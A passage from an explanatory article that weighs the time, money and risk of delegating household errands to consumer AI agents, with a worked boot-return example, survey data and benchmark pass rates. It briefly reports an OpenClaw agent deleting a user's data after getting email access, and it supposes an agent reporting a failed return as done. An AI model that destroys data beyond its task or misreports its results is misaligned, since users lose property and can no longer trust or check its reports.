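# Do people benefit from handing everyday tasks to AI agents?

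## What an agent takes over, and how to count gain and loss

An AI agent is software that takes a goal from a person, plans the steps and carries them out in that person's accounts, apps or web browser. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, does the planning. In 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI all began offering agents for personal use that shop, book, cancel, fill in forms and write messages. Giving an agent such a task counts as delegation, even if the user keeps the right to approve certain steps. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented his company's agent, he likened it to an engineer or a chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

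Whether the user benefits depends a good deal on the task. An agent that handles a return to an online shop may save its user half an hour. It may also take ten minutes of the user's time to instruct and check, get the return wrong, and leave the user to do the whole thing anyway. Judging a case like this requires measuring time, money and mistakes in a common unit.

### One errand, with and without an agent

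Suppose someone buys boots online for 60 dollars and they don't fit. To return them by hand, the buyer searches the inbox for the order confirmation, checks the shop's return deadline, signs in (perhaps after resetting a password), finds the order, selects the boots, gives a reason, chooses between a refund and store credit, and saves the shipping label. The buyer then boxes and tapes up the boots and walks to the drop-off point. A week or two later, the buyer should check the card statement to see whether the money arrived.

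Older home automation can handle only small parts of a task like returning a purchase. A thermostat, an automatic bill payment or an email filter performs an action its owner chose in advance, under conditions the owner also set. A filter can file the shop's confirmation and a calendar alert can ring two days before the deadline, but neither can complete the return form, because every shop's form is different and the buyer never wrote a rule for this one. The advantage of such narrow automation is that it is predictable. The owner of an automatic payment knows that it will pay the bill every month, even when the bill is too high.

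A chatbot, meaning AI software that answers in text but doesn't act for the user, helps more. The buyer can paste in the policy and ask whether boots worn once around the house still qualify, or ask for a draft complaint. The buyer still does all the clicking, so a wrong deadline from the chatbot has no effect until the buyer relies on it.

With an agent, the buyer writes one message: "Return the boots from last week and refund my card, no store credit." The agent then needs access to the buyer's email, to find the order number, and to the buyer's account at the shop. Voorhees (2026), who tried OpenAI's agent in its first week, reports in *OpenAI's Dots* that it started with only its own virtual computer and asked for more tools as tasks required them.

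Next it opens a browser, finds the order and works through the form. At each field it makes a choice that the buyer used to make, such as which of the two pairs in the order to return, what reason to give and what sort of refund to request. Because nobody specified these choices in advance, an agent can deal with a shop it has never used before, but it can also go wrong in ways that a thermostat can't. For example, it can complete the form neatly for the wrong pair of boots, and the result looks much like a success.

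Before submitting the form, the agent will usually stop and show the buyer what it is about to send. The buyer reads and approves it, then gets a label. The agent can't pack the box, but current agents keep working between conversations, so it can watch the inbox for the shop's refund notice over the following days and alert the buyer if none arrives.

The companies that make agents distinguish between answering and acting. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse "doesn’t just answer questions, it actually does the work". Sharma (2026), in *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*, contrasts Google's agent with a chatbot in much the same way. But a single product can do both. ChatGPT began as a chatbot, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) now describe a plugin through which it updates events in a user's calendar. OpenAI's help page *Managing app permissions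 in ChatGPT* treats reading a connected account and taking an action in it as separate matters. For example, a user delegates a small task by telling ChatGPT to enter the deadline for returning a purchase in the calendar, but not by asking it when the deadline is.

### The agents on sale in late 2026

Google presented Gemini Spark in May 2026, Meta launched Muse on 8 September, and OpenAI followed with Dots on 29 September. OpenClaw, which is older than all three, is a free open-source program that people install and run themselves. The three commercial agents can work on computers in their companies' data centres, so a task can continue after the user has put the phone away. Duke University (2026) describes Spark as working even with the user's laptop switched off.

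These agents can have broad access. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, Spark can reply to mail, cancel or move calendar events, and rename or delete files in Google's own services. Through Chrome on the user's computer, it can also access every site where the user is signed in. Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate over a bill. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) explains that a Dot, OpenAI's name for each user's individual agent, can with permission enter logins the user has saved in a password manager. For the British launch, OpenAI made arrangements with retailers including Tesco, John Lewis and Marks & Spencer, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK today*. OpenClaw can use whatever its owner connects to it.

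Other businesses can also restrict the use of agents. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Resy, a restaurant booking service, will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. A user whose agent books tables there could lose both the account and the reservation.

The commercial products have similar rules on permission. Google designed Spark to ask before it sends messages, changes the user's data, buys something or submits a web form, and to hand over the browser when a site requires a password or payment details. Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. A separate program called Sentinel, placed between Muse and the internet, allows each action, blocks it or refers it to the user. Users can let Muse read their mail without letting it send any, and can limit a permission to one task, one transaction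 or a period of time. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every minor action start approving without thinking, so Muse carries out low-risk tasks the user has already authorised without asking again.

OpenAI lets users decide what a Dot may do on its own, except for purchases. Payment runs through ChatGPT Wallet, which is open to eligible subscribers in the United States. *OpenAI向全球ChatGPT Plus用户推送智能体Dots，支持自动盯降价与授权付款* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the user checks the item, the total and the card each time and confirms with face or fingerprint. It also reports that the payment network issues a substitute credential, so neither the shop nor the Dot sees the real card number. OpenClaw's safeguards depend far more on how the owner has set it up. Axios reports that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, described on X how an OpenClaw agent deleted some of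 her data after she gave it access to her email.

Users still need to watch what the agent does. Google calls Spark an experimental feature in early development and says on its help page that the user's active supervision is the most important protection against risk. It also advises against scheduling sensitive tasks, because a user who is offline may be unable to stop a mistake in progress.

Prices have converged on about 20 dollars a month. Muse has a free tier and subscriptions at 20 and 100 dollars. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority. Dots required a plan costing at least 100 dollars until 2 December, when OpenAI added them to its 20-dollar plan. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, links the move to cheaper computing, because on harder everyday tasks the model GPT-6.2 Sol costs OpenAI about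 one-seventh as much to run as GPT-6 Astra, which powered Dots at launch. Mehrotra (2026), in *Gemini Spark is no longer restricted to Google’s priciest Ultra tier*, reported in July that Spark comes with Google's AI Pro plan in the United States. Sharma (2026), in *Google is now emailing Gemini subscribers about a change*, lists that plan at 19.99 dollars a month and the larger AI Ultra plan at 99.99. The OpenClaw software is free, but its users usually pay a model provider for each use.

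### Time as a household expense

Returning boots is an example of what economists call household production, the unpaid work that people do for themselves and their families, such as cooking, cleaning, shopping and paperwork. In 1934, the American economist Margaret Reid proposed that an activity counts as household production if the household could, in principle, have handed it to someone outside. By this test, cooking dinner counts but eating it doesn't. Reid had paid help and shop-bought goods in mind, but her test applies unchanged to AI agents.

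Gary Becker's *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (1965) provides a way to count gain and loss. Economists had treated households as places where people consume what they buy, but Becker treated them more like small factories that combine purchased goods with the members' own time to make what people want, such as a meal or a night's sleep. The full price of each is the money spent on goods plus the time spent, valued at what the person could have earned in it. Suppose a dinner needs 8 dollars of ingredients and 45 minutes of cooking. If an hour is worth 20 dollars, its full price is 23 dollars. A delivered dinner that costs 20 dollars and takes five minutes to order has a full price of about 21.67 dollars, so it is cheaper overall even though it costs 12 dollars more in cash.

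An agent offers the same sort of exchange, in which a person spends some money and a few minutes to save a larger number of minutes. But Robert Pollak and Michael Wachter objected to Becker in 1975 that household time can be pleasant or unpleasant in itself, so an hour of cooking and an hour on hold with an insurer may be different losses even if the person's wage is the same for both. An agent also sometimes fails at its task, which dinner delivery rarely does.

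### The sum

With those complications included, the account for one delegated task looks like this:

> **Net gain per task** = value of an hour × (time by hand − time instructing − time checking) + change in the quality of the result or the pleasure of the task − price − chance of failure × cost of repair − chance of serious loss × its size − lasting loss of attention or skill

Users set their own value for an hour. Becker used the wage, which suits people who could have worked longer. For others, a better guide is what they would pay to avoid an hour of the chore.

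Time by hand covers only the part of the task that the agent takes over. It excludes packing the boots, which takes as long as before. Supervision is the time and effort that go into directing and correcting an agent. Its regular part is instructing and checking, which take up the user's time whether or not the agent succeeds.

Quality and pleasure count as an amount in dollars, positive or negative. An agent that finds a cheaper internet plan adds the saving. One that buys a dull birthday present subtracts something, and so does one that takes over a task the user enjoyed. This item can outweigh all the others when the user would never have done the task, which is often the case in OpenAI's own examples. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that notices that a television the user bought some weeks ago now costs 300 dollars less, checks the shop's price-match policy and,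 once the user approves, starts a refund request. Few people recheck the price of a television they already own, so for most users the Dot saves no time and the whole benefit is the 300 dollars, if the shop refunds it.

The price of a task is its share of the subscription. A 20-dollar plan that handles 20 tasks a month costs 1 dollar per task.

Failure and serious loss enter the count as expected values, meaning the chance of the event multiplied by the loss it would cause. An ordinary failure has to be repaired, which may mean a quick correction or doing the job over. Purchase terms can reduce the loss from a wrong order. For example, when Muse pays through Link, a payment service from Stripe, eligible purchases come with no-fee returns. A serious loss is a rare failure whose harm far exceeds the value of the task, such as a drained account or deleted records. Lasting loss of attention or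 skill is the hardest item to estimate, because it builds up over many tasks and isn't visible in any one of them.

### A worked example

Suppose the online part of the boot return takes 40 minutes by hand, at a shop with a bad website. Instructing the agent and checking its work take 10 minutes together. The buyer's time is worth 20 dollars an hour, using the agent costs 1 dollar, and the agent succeeds 55 percent of the time. When it fails, the buyer notices and does the return by hand, which takes another 40 minutes, worth 13.33 dollars. Once in 1,000 tasks, something goes badly wrong and costs 500 dollars. Quality counts as zero because the boots go back either way, and pleasure counts as zero because nobody enjoys return forms. Lasting losses also count as zero for now.

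| Item | Calculation | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 30 minutes at 20 dollars an hour | +10.00 |
| Price | one-twentieth of a 20-dollar plan | −1.00 |
| Ordinary failure | 0.45 × 13.33 | −6.00 |
| Serious loss | 0.001 × 500 | −0.50 |
| **Net gain** | | **+2.50** |

The gain is 2.50 dollars, or seven and a half minutes of the buyer's time. This is much less than the half hour saved when the agent turns a 40-minute job into a 10-minute one, mostly because the agent sometimes fails.

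It is also an average, and no single return matches it. Leaving the rare disaster aside, the buyer comes out 9 dollars ahead when the agent succeeds and 4.33 dollars behind when it fails, having spent a dollar and ten minutes for nothing. With these numbers, almost half of all attempts end in a loss. Two attempts, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence about whether the agent is worth using.

Because a failure here means doing the task by hand, the sum simplifies. The agent saves the full 40 minutes when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, and the 10 minutes of instructing and checking are gone in both cases:

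> Net gain = value of an hour × (success rate × time by hand − time instructing and checking) − price − expected serious loss

The buyer's costs, whatever the outcome, total 4.83 dollars: 3.33 for the ten minutes, 1 for the price and 0.50 for the serious loss. The benefit is 13.33 dollars times the success rate, so the buyer breaks even at a success rate of just over 36 percent and does better alone below that. At 90 percent the net gain rises to 7.17 dollars. The 55 percent is an assumption, but a plausible one, since 凤凰网 mentions a test on everyday tasks in which even the most advanced models failed more than a third of the time.

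Now take a shop with a good website, where the same return needs 10 minutes by hand, and leave the rest alone.

| Success rate | 40-minute task | 10-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| 36 percent | about 0 | −3.63 |
| 55 percent | +2.50 | −3.00 |
| 90 percent | +7.17 | −1.83 |
| 100 percent | +8.50 | −1.50 |

Delegating the short task is a net loss even with a perfect agent, because instructing and checking take ten minutes, as long as doing the task by hand, and the price and the risk come on top. Delegation breaks even on a task that takes a little over 26 minutes by hand if the agent succeeds 55 percent of the time, and about 16 minutes if it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Even at 100 percent, the threshold is 14.5 minutes. Only less instructing and checking, a lower price or a smaller risk can reduce it further.

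The gain depends on how much the user values an hour. If an hour is worth 40 dollars, handing over the 40-minute return gains the user 6.50 dollars. At 10 dollars an hour the gain is 0.50, and at 7.50 it is zero. The gain also depends on the agent's price, and a subscription costs the same however much people use it. Before subtracting that price, each 40-minute task is worth 3.50 dollars, so a 20-dollar plan needs six such tasks a month to pay for itself and a 100-dollar plan needs 29. Few households have that many returns to make. Once the month is paid for, another task adds nothing to the bill, so its price counts as zero.

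The gain also depends on how much work a failure leaves for the buyer, so two agents with the same success rate can have quite different results for their users. If the agent completes most of the task and the buyer can fix the rest in 20 minutes, the gain more than doubles, to 5.50. If the buyer has to spend 20 minutes cancelling the return of the wrong pair before starting over, the gain turns into a loss of 0.50.

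The example also assumes that the buyer notices every failure. Suppose the buyer misses one in ten. The agent reports that it has arranged the return, the buyer believes it, the deadline passes, and the 60 dollars are lost. Each missed failure now costs 60 dollars instead of 13.33, which raises the average cost of a failure to 18 dollars and cuts the net gain from 2.50 to 0.40. The net gain reaches zero when about 12 percent of failures go unnoticed. People tend to monitor a usually reliable machine too little, a habit known as automation complacency, so we can't assume the buyer will notice every failure. Reading the agent's report more carefully may not help with a refund, because the evidence is on a card statement that arrives two weeks later.

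## Choosing which tasks to hand over

The same agent can leave its user $2.50 better off at one shop and $3 worse off at another, because it saves little time when a shop's website is already good. The benefit therefore depends a lot on which tasks people give it. Some chores it can't do, some take longer to explain than to do, and some are worth doing oneself.

### Where the hours go

Each year, interviewers for the American Time Use Survey ask people aged 15 and over how they spent the previous day. In 2025, Americans spent just under two hours a day on household activities and another 41 minutes buying goods and services, including travel time, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities*.

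Most of the two hours is physical work. Cooking and washing up take 43 minutes, housework 34, the garden 11, pets 8, and repairs, vehicles and appliances about 10. Software can't do these chores itself, and if an agent orders dinner or books a cleaner, the household pays someone else to do the work. None of the three big commercial agents comes with a robot, and adding one would require a separate calculation that includes its purchase price and repairs.

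The paperwork, planning and buying that software can reach add up to much less:

| Activity | Minutes a day, averaged over everyone | People who do it on a given day | Minutes that day for those who do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organising and planning | 8 | 15.4% | 53 |
| Household finances | 2 | 3.2% | 62 |
| Buying consumer goods | 18 | 34.8% | 52 |
| Personal mail, email and messages | 3 | 7.8% | 37 |

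Together these tasks take about half an hour a day, compared with an hour and three quarters for physical chores. Even half an hour overstates what an agent could take over, since 7 of the 18 minutes spent buying things go on groceries, which many people still buy in a shop.

The last column of the table is more encouraging, because it shows that the few people who do household paperwork on any one day spend about an hour on it. In the boot example, if the agent succeeded 55 percent of the time, delegation was worthwhile only for tasks of more than 26 minutes. An insurance claim that takes the whole hour is well over that threshold, but six small errands that fill the same hour are each too short to be worth delegating. We can't tell from the averages which case is more common.

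Everyday frustrations, such as cancelling subscriptions and dealing with spam calls, cost U.S. households an estimated 165 billion dollars a year in lost time and money, or roughly 1,250 dollars per household, according to Tech Newsday's *‘Annoyance economy’ drains $165B a year from U.S. households, report finds* (2026). The estimate comes from a team led by the Stanford economist Neale Mahoney and Chad Maisel of Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group. An agent could recover only part of that total, because it also includes things like hidden fees, which a shop charges no matter who fills in the form.

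### The planning that time diaries miss

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' time-use survey counts only a person's main activity at each moment. If someone plans the week's dinners while driving to work, it records only the drive. Sociologists call this kind of planning cognitive household labour. *The Cognitive Dimension of Household Labor* (Daminger, 2019), based on interviews with 70 parents from 35 American couples, divides this labour into four parts: anticipating a need, identifying options, deciding among them and monitoring the result.

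In Behavioral Scientist's *How Couples Share “Cognitive Labor” and Why it Matters*, Daminger describes a mother she calls Chelsea, who noticed that her toddler was waking up earlier each morning and foresaw a lack of sleep (anticipating). Chelsea asked other parents for advice, learned about clocks that turn green when a child may get up, and compared models (identifying options). Then she bought one (deciding) and watched whether her son stayed in bed (monitoring).

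An agent could have done most of the comparing, since finding options means searching and sorting, which are among the things agents do best. It could also have bought the clock, but choosing a more expensive model was a matter of taste, so Chelsea would probably want to approve that choice.

Anticipating and monitoring are harder to hand over, because an agent has access only to what passes through the accounts it can read. It can detect that an insurance policy is about to renew or that a refund hasn't arrived, but not that a child has outgrown his winter coat. Still, access to an inbox alone can be useful. Caplan (2026), in *How I'm Using AI Agents*, tested a dozen agents and reports that in one week they booked his train tickets and alerted him to an important contract he had overlooked. This is one enthusiastic tester's experience, but finding the contract does count as anticipation,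 since he hadn't asked about it.

In 26 of the 32 different-sex couples Daminger reports on, the woman did more cognitive labour than the man. Women more often took the lead in noticing what needed doing and checking that it got done, while couples often shared the search for options and usually decided together. An agent that waits for instructions therefore helps most with the work that couples already tend to share. Whoever keeps track of the car's oil changes still has to remember when one is due, and now also has to tell the agent and check that it made the appointment. Daminger's couples were college-educated and mostly white or Asian, so the pattern may differ elsewhere.

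Aviv, Waizman and colleagues (2024) found similar results in a larger survey, reported in *Cognitive household labor*. They asked 322 mothers of young children how they and their partners divided the planning and execution of 30 common tasks. The mothers reported doing 73 percent of the planning and 64 percent of the physical work. Those with a larger share of the planning reported more depression, stress and burnout, whereas a larger share of the physical work was associated only with a worse relationship. The mothers answered for both partners, and a survey at one point in time can't establish whether planning causes stress or stressed people feel the planning more. If planning does cause stress, handing over a few minutes of it could be worth more than the same time valued at an hourly wage.

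*A typology of US parents' mental loads*, which uses a survey of 3,000 parents, finds that mothers do most of the cognitive work for daily tasks related to the family's wellbeing, while fathers do most of it for occasional tasks such as maintenance and finances. Finances consist largely of documents, accounts and deadlines, so today's agents may well suit the typical father's tasks better than the typical mother's.

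### What people say they would hand over

The most detailed evidence on what people want to hand over comes from Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. Between April and July 2026, they surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents, five in each of nine areas of life. Each person saw one randomly chosen task per area, which gave 2,601 answers. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

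| Area | Average (0–4) | Some of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | booking, packing lists, lost baggage |
| Communication | 2.37 | drafting messages, appointments, customer service |
| Learning | 2.26 | language practice, study materials |
| Household | 2.09 | recipes, minor repairs, heating and lighting |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | budgets, subscriptions, credit |
| Work | 1.96 | expense claims, job applications |
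| Physical health | 1.95 | symptoms, medication, training plans |
| Creative work | 1.93 | writing, video, game design |
| Mental health | 1.51 | journaling, coping with stress |

A score of 2 means "a moderate amount", so even travel scores less than halfway between a moderate amount and a lot. Only 15 percent of all answers favored handing over the entire task, and 16 percent favored handing over none of it. People also disagreed in ways the averages don't show. In personal finance, 17 percent wanted the AI to do everything and almost 19 percent wanted it to do nothing. Individual tasks drew fewer than 60 answers each on average, which is too few to rank them, so we can't tell from the communication score whether people feel the same about phoning an insurer as about writing to a friend.

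Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how well each of several attitudes predicted the wish for automation, holding the others constant. Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor. People wanted 0.47 points more automation for each extra point of trust on a five-point scale. They also wanted more if they were happy for the AI to take the lead, had already used AI for that task, or expected to save money. Concern about privacy was high for finance and mental health, but it made no difference once the model included the other factors. The trust result needs some caution, because people rated their trust and their wish for automation within minutes of each other, for the same imaginary agent. Someone who likes the idea of automating a task may rate both highly.

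Concern about fulfilment worked in the opposite direction. Some people would turn down a perfect agent because they'd rather do the task themselves. The survey asked how worried people would be that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI could fully perform the task. Each extra point of worry went with an automation score 0.08 points lower, a difference of about 0.3 points between "not at all" and "extremely" worried. This association remained after the adjustments, but it was small compared with trust, where the same distance on the scale went with a difference of 1.9 points.

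They wouldn't pay much for most tasks either. The median answer was 10 dollars to have a task automated as a one-time service, or 5 dollars a month as a subscription. About three in ten answers were zero. At 5 dollars a month per task, a 20-dollar monthly plan would have to handle four tasks to be worth its price. These payments were hypothetical, and people may actually pay less than they say they would.

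The respondents also knew AI unusually well. More than half used a chatbot or similar program at least daily, 88 percent called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI, and 62 percent viewed it positively. The general public is probably more reluctant, as surveys by Conjointly, a Sydney market research firm, suggest. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that 26 percent of 1,442 Australian adults would consider using a personal agent and 51 percent would not. Among 1,385 Americans, 32 percent would consider it.

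Conjointly asked which of ten common tasks people would let an agent carry out without checking with them first. Half of the Australians and 40 percent of the Americans chose none. The Australians' answers on particular tasks were:

| Task without prior approval | Would allow it |
|---|---|
| Adding items to a shopping list | 25% |
| Negotiating a lower bill | 19% |
| Managing a calendar | 17% |
| Making a restaurant reservation | 17% |
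| Booking flights or holidays | 8% |
| Making a purchase | 7% |

Travel is near the bottom of this list and at the top of Wheeler's. Part of the gap must come from the different samples, but the questions differ too. Someone can want an agent to do nearly all the work of finding a flight and still want to book it themselves. When Wheeler and colleagues asked open questions about how the AI should do a task, some people described this arrangement, such as an agent that finds appointment times and asks before confirming one. But explicit requests to keep the final say appeared in only 9 percent of the answers, so the survey is weaker evidence that people want this control than its quotations suggest. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), a study of agents for household energy, all the participants at first preferred an agent that advises and acts only with explicit permission,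 though some could imagine giving it more freedom as they came to trust it.

People are most willing to let an agent work unsupervised on the tasks where it helps them least. Adding milk to a shopping list takes a few seconds, so an agent that does it flawlessly saves almost nothing, whereas comparing flights can take an evening. The survey answers reflect people's fears fairly well, but they are a poor guide to which tasks people would benefit from handing over.

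### What early users handed over

Usage records show which tasks people actually hand over, which can differ from the ones they say they want to. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied the agent built into Comet, Perplexity's web browser. All but one of them worked at Perplexity. They classified every request that a random sample of 100,000 users gave the agent between July and October 2025. Personal matters made up 55 percent of requests, work 30 percent and education 16 percent.

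The most common task was help with course exercises, at 9 percent. Searching for products made up 6 percent, summarising product information 5 percent and managing account settings or profiles 4 percent. Buying products wasn't among the ten most common tasks, even though shopping for goods was the largest category of personal use. Searching appeared in 93 percent of requests about flights. So early users mostly asked for things they could read and then act on themselves, which is closer to what a chatbot does than to completing an errand such as returning a purchase.

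The product was new, and its users were early adopters. People in digital technology made up 28 percent of those who tried the agent, and Perplexity was promoting Comet to students just as the autumn term began. The agent was also more than a year older than those now on sale. Each request counts once whether the agent saved half an hour or wasted it, so the data show what people tried but not whether they benefited.

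There are anecdotes of gains at home. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks and save money*, from November 2026, describes Megan Roszak, an executive coach with 11-year-old twins. Her agent handles returns to the online marketplaces Poshmark and Etsy and has recovered $250 for her. She also used it to book an appointment with her electricity company, which she said saved her several phone calls and about 40 minutes.

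The agent saved her time on the appointment, which she had to deal with anyway. She used to let the returns go, so her gain there is the 250 dollars, less whatever time she spent instructing the agent and checking its work. Both figures come from a satisfied user whom a journalist chose to interview, and people whose agents returned the wrong item are less likely to appear in an article about saving money.

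Handing over tasks that people would otherwise skip can also waste their time. In *Making the unnecessary easier*, Cook describes someone in a video about uses for AI whose agent checked technology news sites every 30 minutes. Cook observes that this takes less effort than visiting the sites every half hour, but more than not following the news in real time. Roszak's abandoned returns were worth 250 dollars to her, but a half-hourly news alert may be worth nothing and still takes time to read.

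### Six things to ask about a task

Users can replace the arithmetic in the net-gain formula with six questions. How long does the task take by hand? Do they dislike it? Can they check the result quickly? Can a mistake be undone? How much harm would a mistake do? Would they miss doing the task?

The time an agent saves adds up when a task repeats. Explaining a weekly grocery order, including brands, quantities and what to do when something is out of stock, might take half an hour, but the user does it only once. Suppose the order takes 25 minutes by hand, the agent gets it right 90 percent of the time, and the values for time, price and risk are the same as in the boots example. If checking takes 5 minutes a week, the user gains $4.33 a week and recovers the cost of the explanation in the third week. If checking takes 15 minutes, the weekly gain is $1 and recovery takes ten weeks. Yang, Yonack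 and colleagues similarly suggest that tasks users can easily complete by hand may not be worth delegating.

An hour saved is worth more when the task is tedious, so the same person may sensibly value it at 40 dollars for waiting on hold and at nothing for choosing a hotel.

How easy a result is to check has little to do with how hard it was to produce. A user can check a calendar entry at a glance and a cancelled subscription by looking at the next card statement. One of Wheeler's respondents wanted the agent to show proof that it had cancelled a subscription. Checking that a flight is the best available is much harder, because the user would have to repeat the search. A sorted inbox is also hard to check, because a wrongly archived message is out of sight and the user is unlikely to find it.

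Whether a mistake can be undone often depends on a single step near the end of a task. A wrong date only wastes time until the traveller buys a non-refundable ticket, when it can cost the whole fare. This is a reason to hand over only part of a task and have the agent stop before the step that can't be reversed. Knutsson (2026), in *8 seriously annoying tasks you can hand off to an AI agent*, recommends starting small and gives examples such as watching flight prices and tracking deadlines. An agent that only watches does nothing that would need to be undone, although a missed alert can still be expensive.

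Tasks also differ in how much harm a mistake can do. An agent can order the wrong cereal every week without doing much harm, but one wrong dose of medicine can injure someone. For most chores, the value of doing the task oneself is a matter of taste, but a birthday message is worth less to the person who receives it if a friend's software wrote and sent it, even if it is well written.

The table applies these questions to ten common tasks. The entries are judgements for a typical user, not measurements, and circumstances such as a bad website or a special diet can change any of them.

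| Task | Time and tedium | Checking | Undoing a mistake | Cost of a mistake | Value of doing it oneself | What to hand over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | 10–40 minutes, tedious | Easy for the label, slow for the refund | Possible until the deadline | Price of the item | None | All of it, if the website is bad |
| Bill negotiation | Long, very tedious | Easy, on the next bill | Hard after agreeing to a new contract | Small to moderate | None | The haggling, but not acceptance of new terms |
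| Calendar | Seconds per entry | A glance | Easy | A missed appointment | Little | Batches, such as a school's dates for the term |
| Groceries | About half an hour, every week | Easy, from the basket | Easy before delivery | Small, except with allergies | Some, for keen cooks | Filling the basket |
| Travel | Hours, tedious for some | Easy for dates and price, hard for "best" | Often expensive | Hundreds of dollars | Some people enjoy it | The search, but not the payment |
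| Email | Some every day, tedious | Hard, because omissions are invisible | Easy for labels, impossible once sent | Usually small, occasionally large | Little | Sorting and drafts, but not sending or deleting |
| Subscriptions | Long to track down, tedious | Easy, on the card statement | Usually possible, perhaps at a higher price | Small | None | Finding and cancelling, once the user has picked |
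| Investing | Short once set up | Very hard, since luck hides errors for years | Expensive | Very large | Some | Collecting statements, but no trades |
| Medication | Minutes a day | Needs medical knowledge | Impossible after a dose | Injury | High, for safety | Reminders and refill requests, but no changes of dose |
| Messages to friends | Minutes, seldom tedious | Easy | Rarely possible | Hurt feelings | High | Finding a date to meet |

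Returns, bills and subscriptions are the best tasks to hand over. They take long enough to be worth explaining to an agent, hardly anyone enjoys them, and the customer can eventually check a bill or card statement to see whether the agent succeeded. Bill negotiation has the further advantage that the customer keeps the old price if the company refuses. Nearly a fifth of the Australians would let an agent negotiate unsupervised, which seems sensible as long as the agent can't sign a new contract.

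Handing over email is less clearly worthwhile than its popularity suggests. An agent can take on the tedious, endless sorting, but losing a single message from a landlord or a hospital can do more harm than months of sorting do good. A user can reduce that risk by having the agent label messages and leave them all in the inbox. Investing is a poor task to hand over because someone who buys a broad fund and leaves it alone already spends very little time on it. An agent would save them only a few minutes while putting their life savings at risk.

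### Who stands to gain more

The answers in the table depend on the user, partly because some people's time is worth more than others'. Yang, Yonack and colleagues found the heaviest use of agents in richer countries and in occupations such as technology, finance and marketing. That is what one would expect if people use agents more when their time is worth more, though familiarity with software probably explains some of it too.

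Parents of young children, especially mothers, have more planning to hand over. Women spend 13 minutes a day on household management and men spend 7, according to the Bureau, but the diaries leave out planning done while busy with something else. Yet women in the Australian survey were slightly less open to agents than men (24 percent compared with 28 percent).

The calculation suggests that disabled people gain more than average. Suppose a web form that takes most people 40 minutes takes someone with a tremor or poor eyesight 80. If instructing and checking the agent also takes twice as long, 20 minutes instead of 10, the net gain at a 55 percent success rate rises from 2.50 dollars to 6.50. If the person can instruct and check by voice in the usual 10 minutes, it rises to 9.83. These figures are based on assumed times, not results from users, and they depend on the user being able to check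 the result. A blind user can't do that if a screen reader can't read the confirmation page.

The same reasoning applies to older people who find websites difficult, but they're the least willing to try agents. In Conjointly's Australian survey, 12 percent of people over 55 would consider using an agent, compared with 38 percent of those under 30. Of the over-55s, 65 percent wouldn't trust one with any of the ten tasks unsupervised. AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, is more optimistic. In *Watching Your Wallet* (Vasconcelos, 2026), its representative Stephen Perrine recommends AI for automating a budget, tracking expenses and lowering bills, though he offers this as advice and doesn't measure what anyone saved.

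Carers often do the paperwork of two households. On a given day, about 5 percent of Americans help an adult outside their own household, and they spend an hour on it. That hour includes housework and lifts as well as forms, so an agent could take over only some of it. A carer who delegates the forms must give the agent access to another person's email or bank account. That person bears the loss if the agent makes a mistake, and may never have agreed to its use.

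## Checking that the agent finishes the job and gets a good result

Handing over a well-chosen task still doesn't help the user if the agent can't complete it. The boot example assumed a success rate of 55 percent, which is about the best any model achieved in *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of everyday work. It has 77 tasks in eight areas, including shopping, travel, careers and health. One task is to find a bag under 75 dollars that suits a full day's backpacking, and another is to find one to three studios to rent.

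### What counts as finished

Requests like these have many good answers, so Huang and colleagues wrote success criteria for each task, 7.6 on average, before any agent started. An agent may recommend any studios, but it has to add up the monthly costs correctly, stay under the user's limits and cite a listing page that shows each rent. The criteria also cover needs that a user would probably forget to mention, such as advice about the cold for someone moving from Florida to Minnesota.

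Software checks the arithmetic and compares the agent's claims with the web pages it cites. GPT-5.4, a language model, then scores each part of the result from 1 to 5. Its scores matched those of two human graders about as closely as the graders' scores matched each other. A task passes if its weighted score is at least 85 percent and no part scores below 3. The strict pass rate is the share of tasks that pass.

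Huang and colleagues tested 23 configurations, each a combination of a model, the program that runs it and a setting for how much reasoning the model does. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first, each passing 42 of the 77 tasks (54.55 percent). GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the model that powered OpenAI's Dots at launch, passed 38 tasks each. Across all 23 configurations, 32 percent of attempts passed.

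GPT-6 Sol passed 30 percent of tasks at the lowest effort setting and 45 percent at the highest. The average time per task rose from two minutes to almost nine, which matters little to someone who is doing something else meanwhile, and the computing cost rose fivefold. The pass rate fell twice as effort increased, once by one task and once by two, but drops that small may well be due to chance.

The program running the model also affected the results. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32 percent of tasks in OpenAI's Codex and 13 percent in a rival program, Qwen Code. So we can't infer the success rate of Spark, Muse or Dots from this ranking, even if we know which model each one uses. Huang and colleagues ran the models in programs made mainly for programmers, and a consumer product could do better or worse. They also repeated any attempt that crashed or ran out of time until they got a clean run, whereas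 a user at home would count the crash or timeout as a failure.

### What a failed task is still worth

The pass rate depends heavily on where the line is. Huang and colleagues recalculated it for other minimum scores, still requiring at least 3 on every part:

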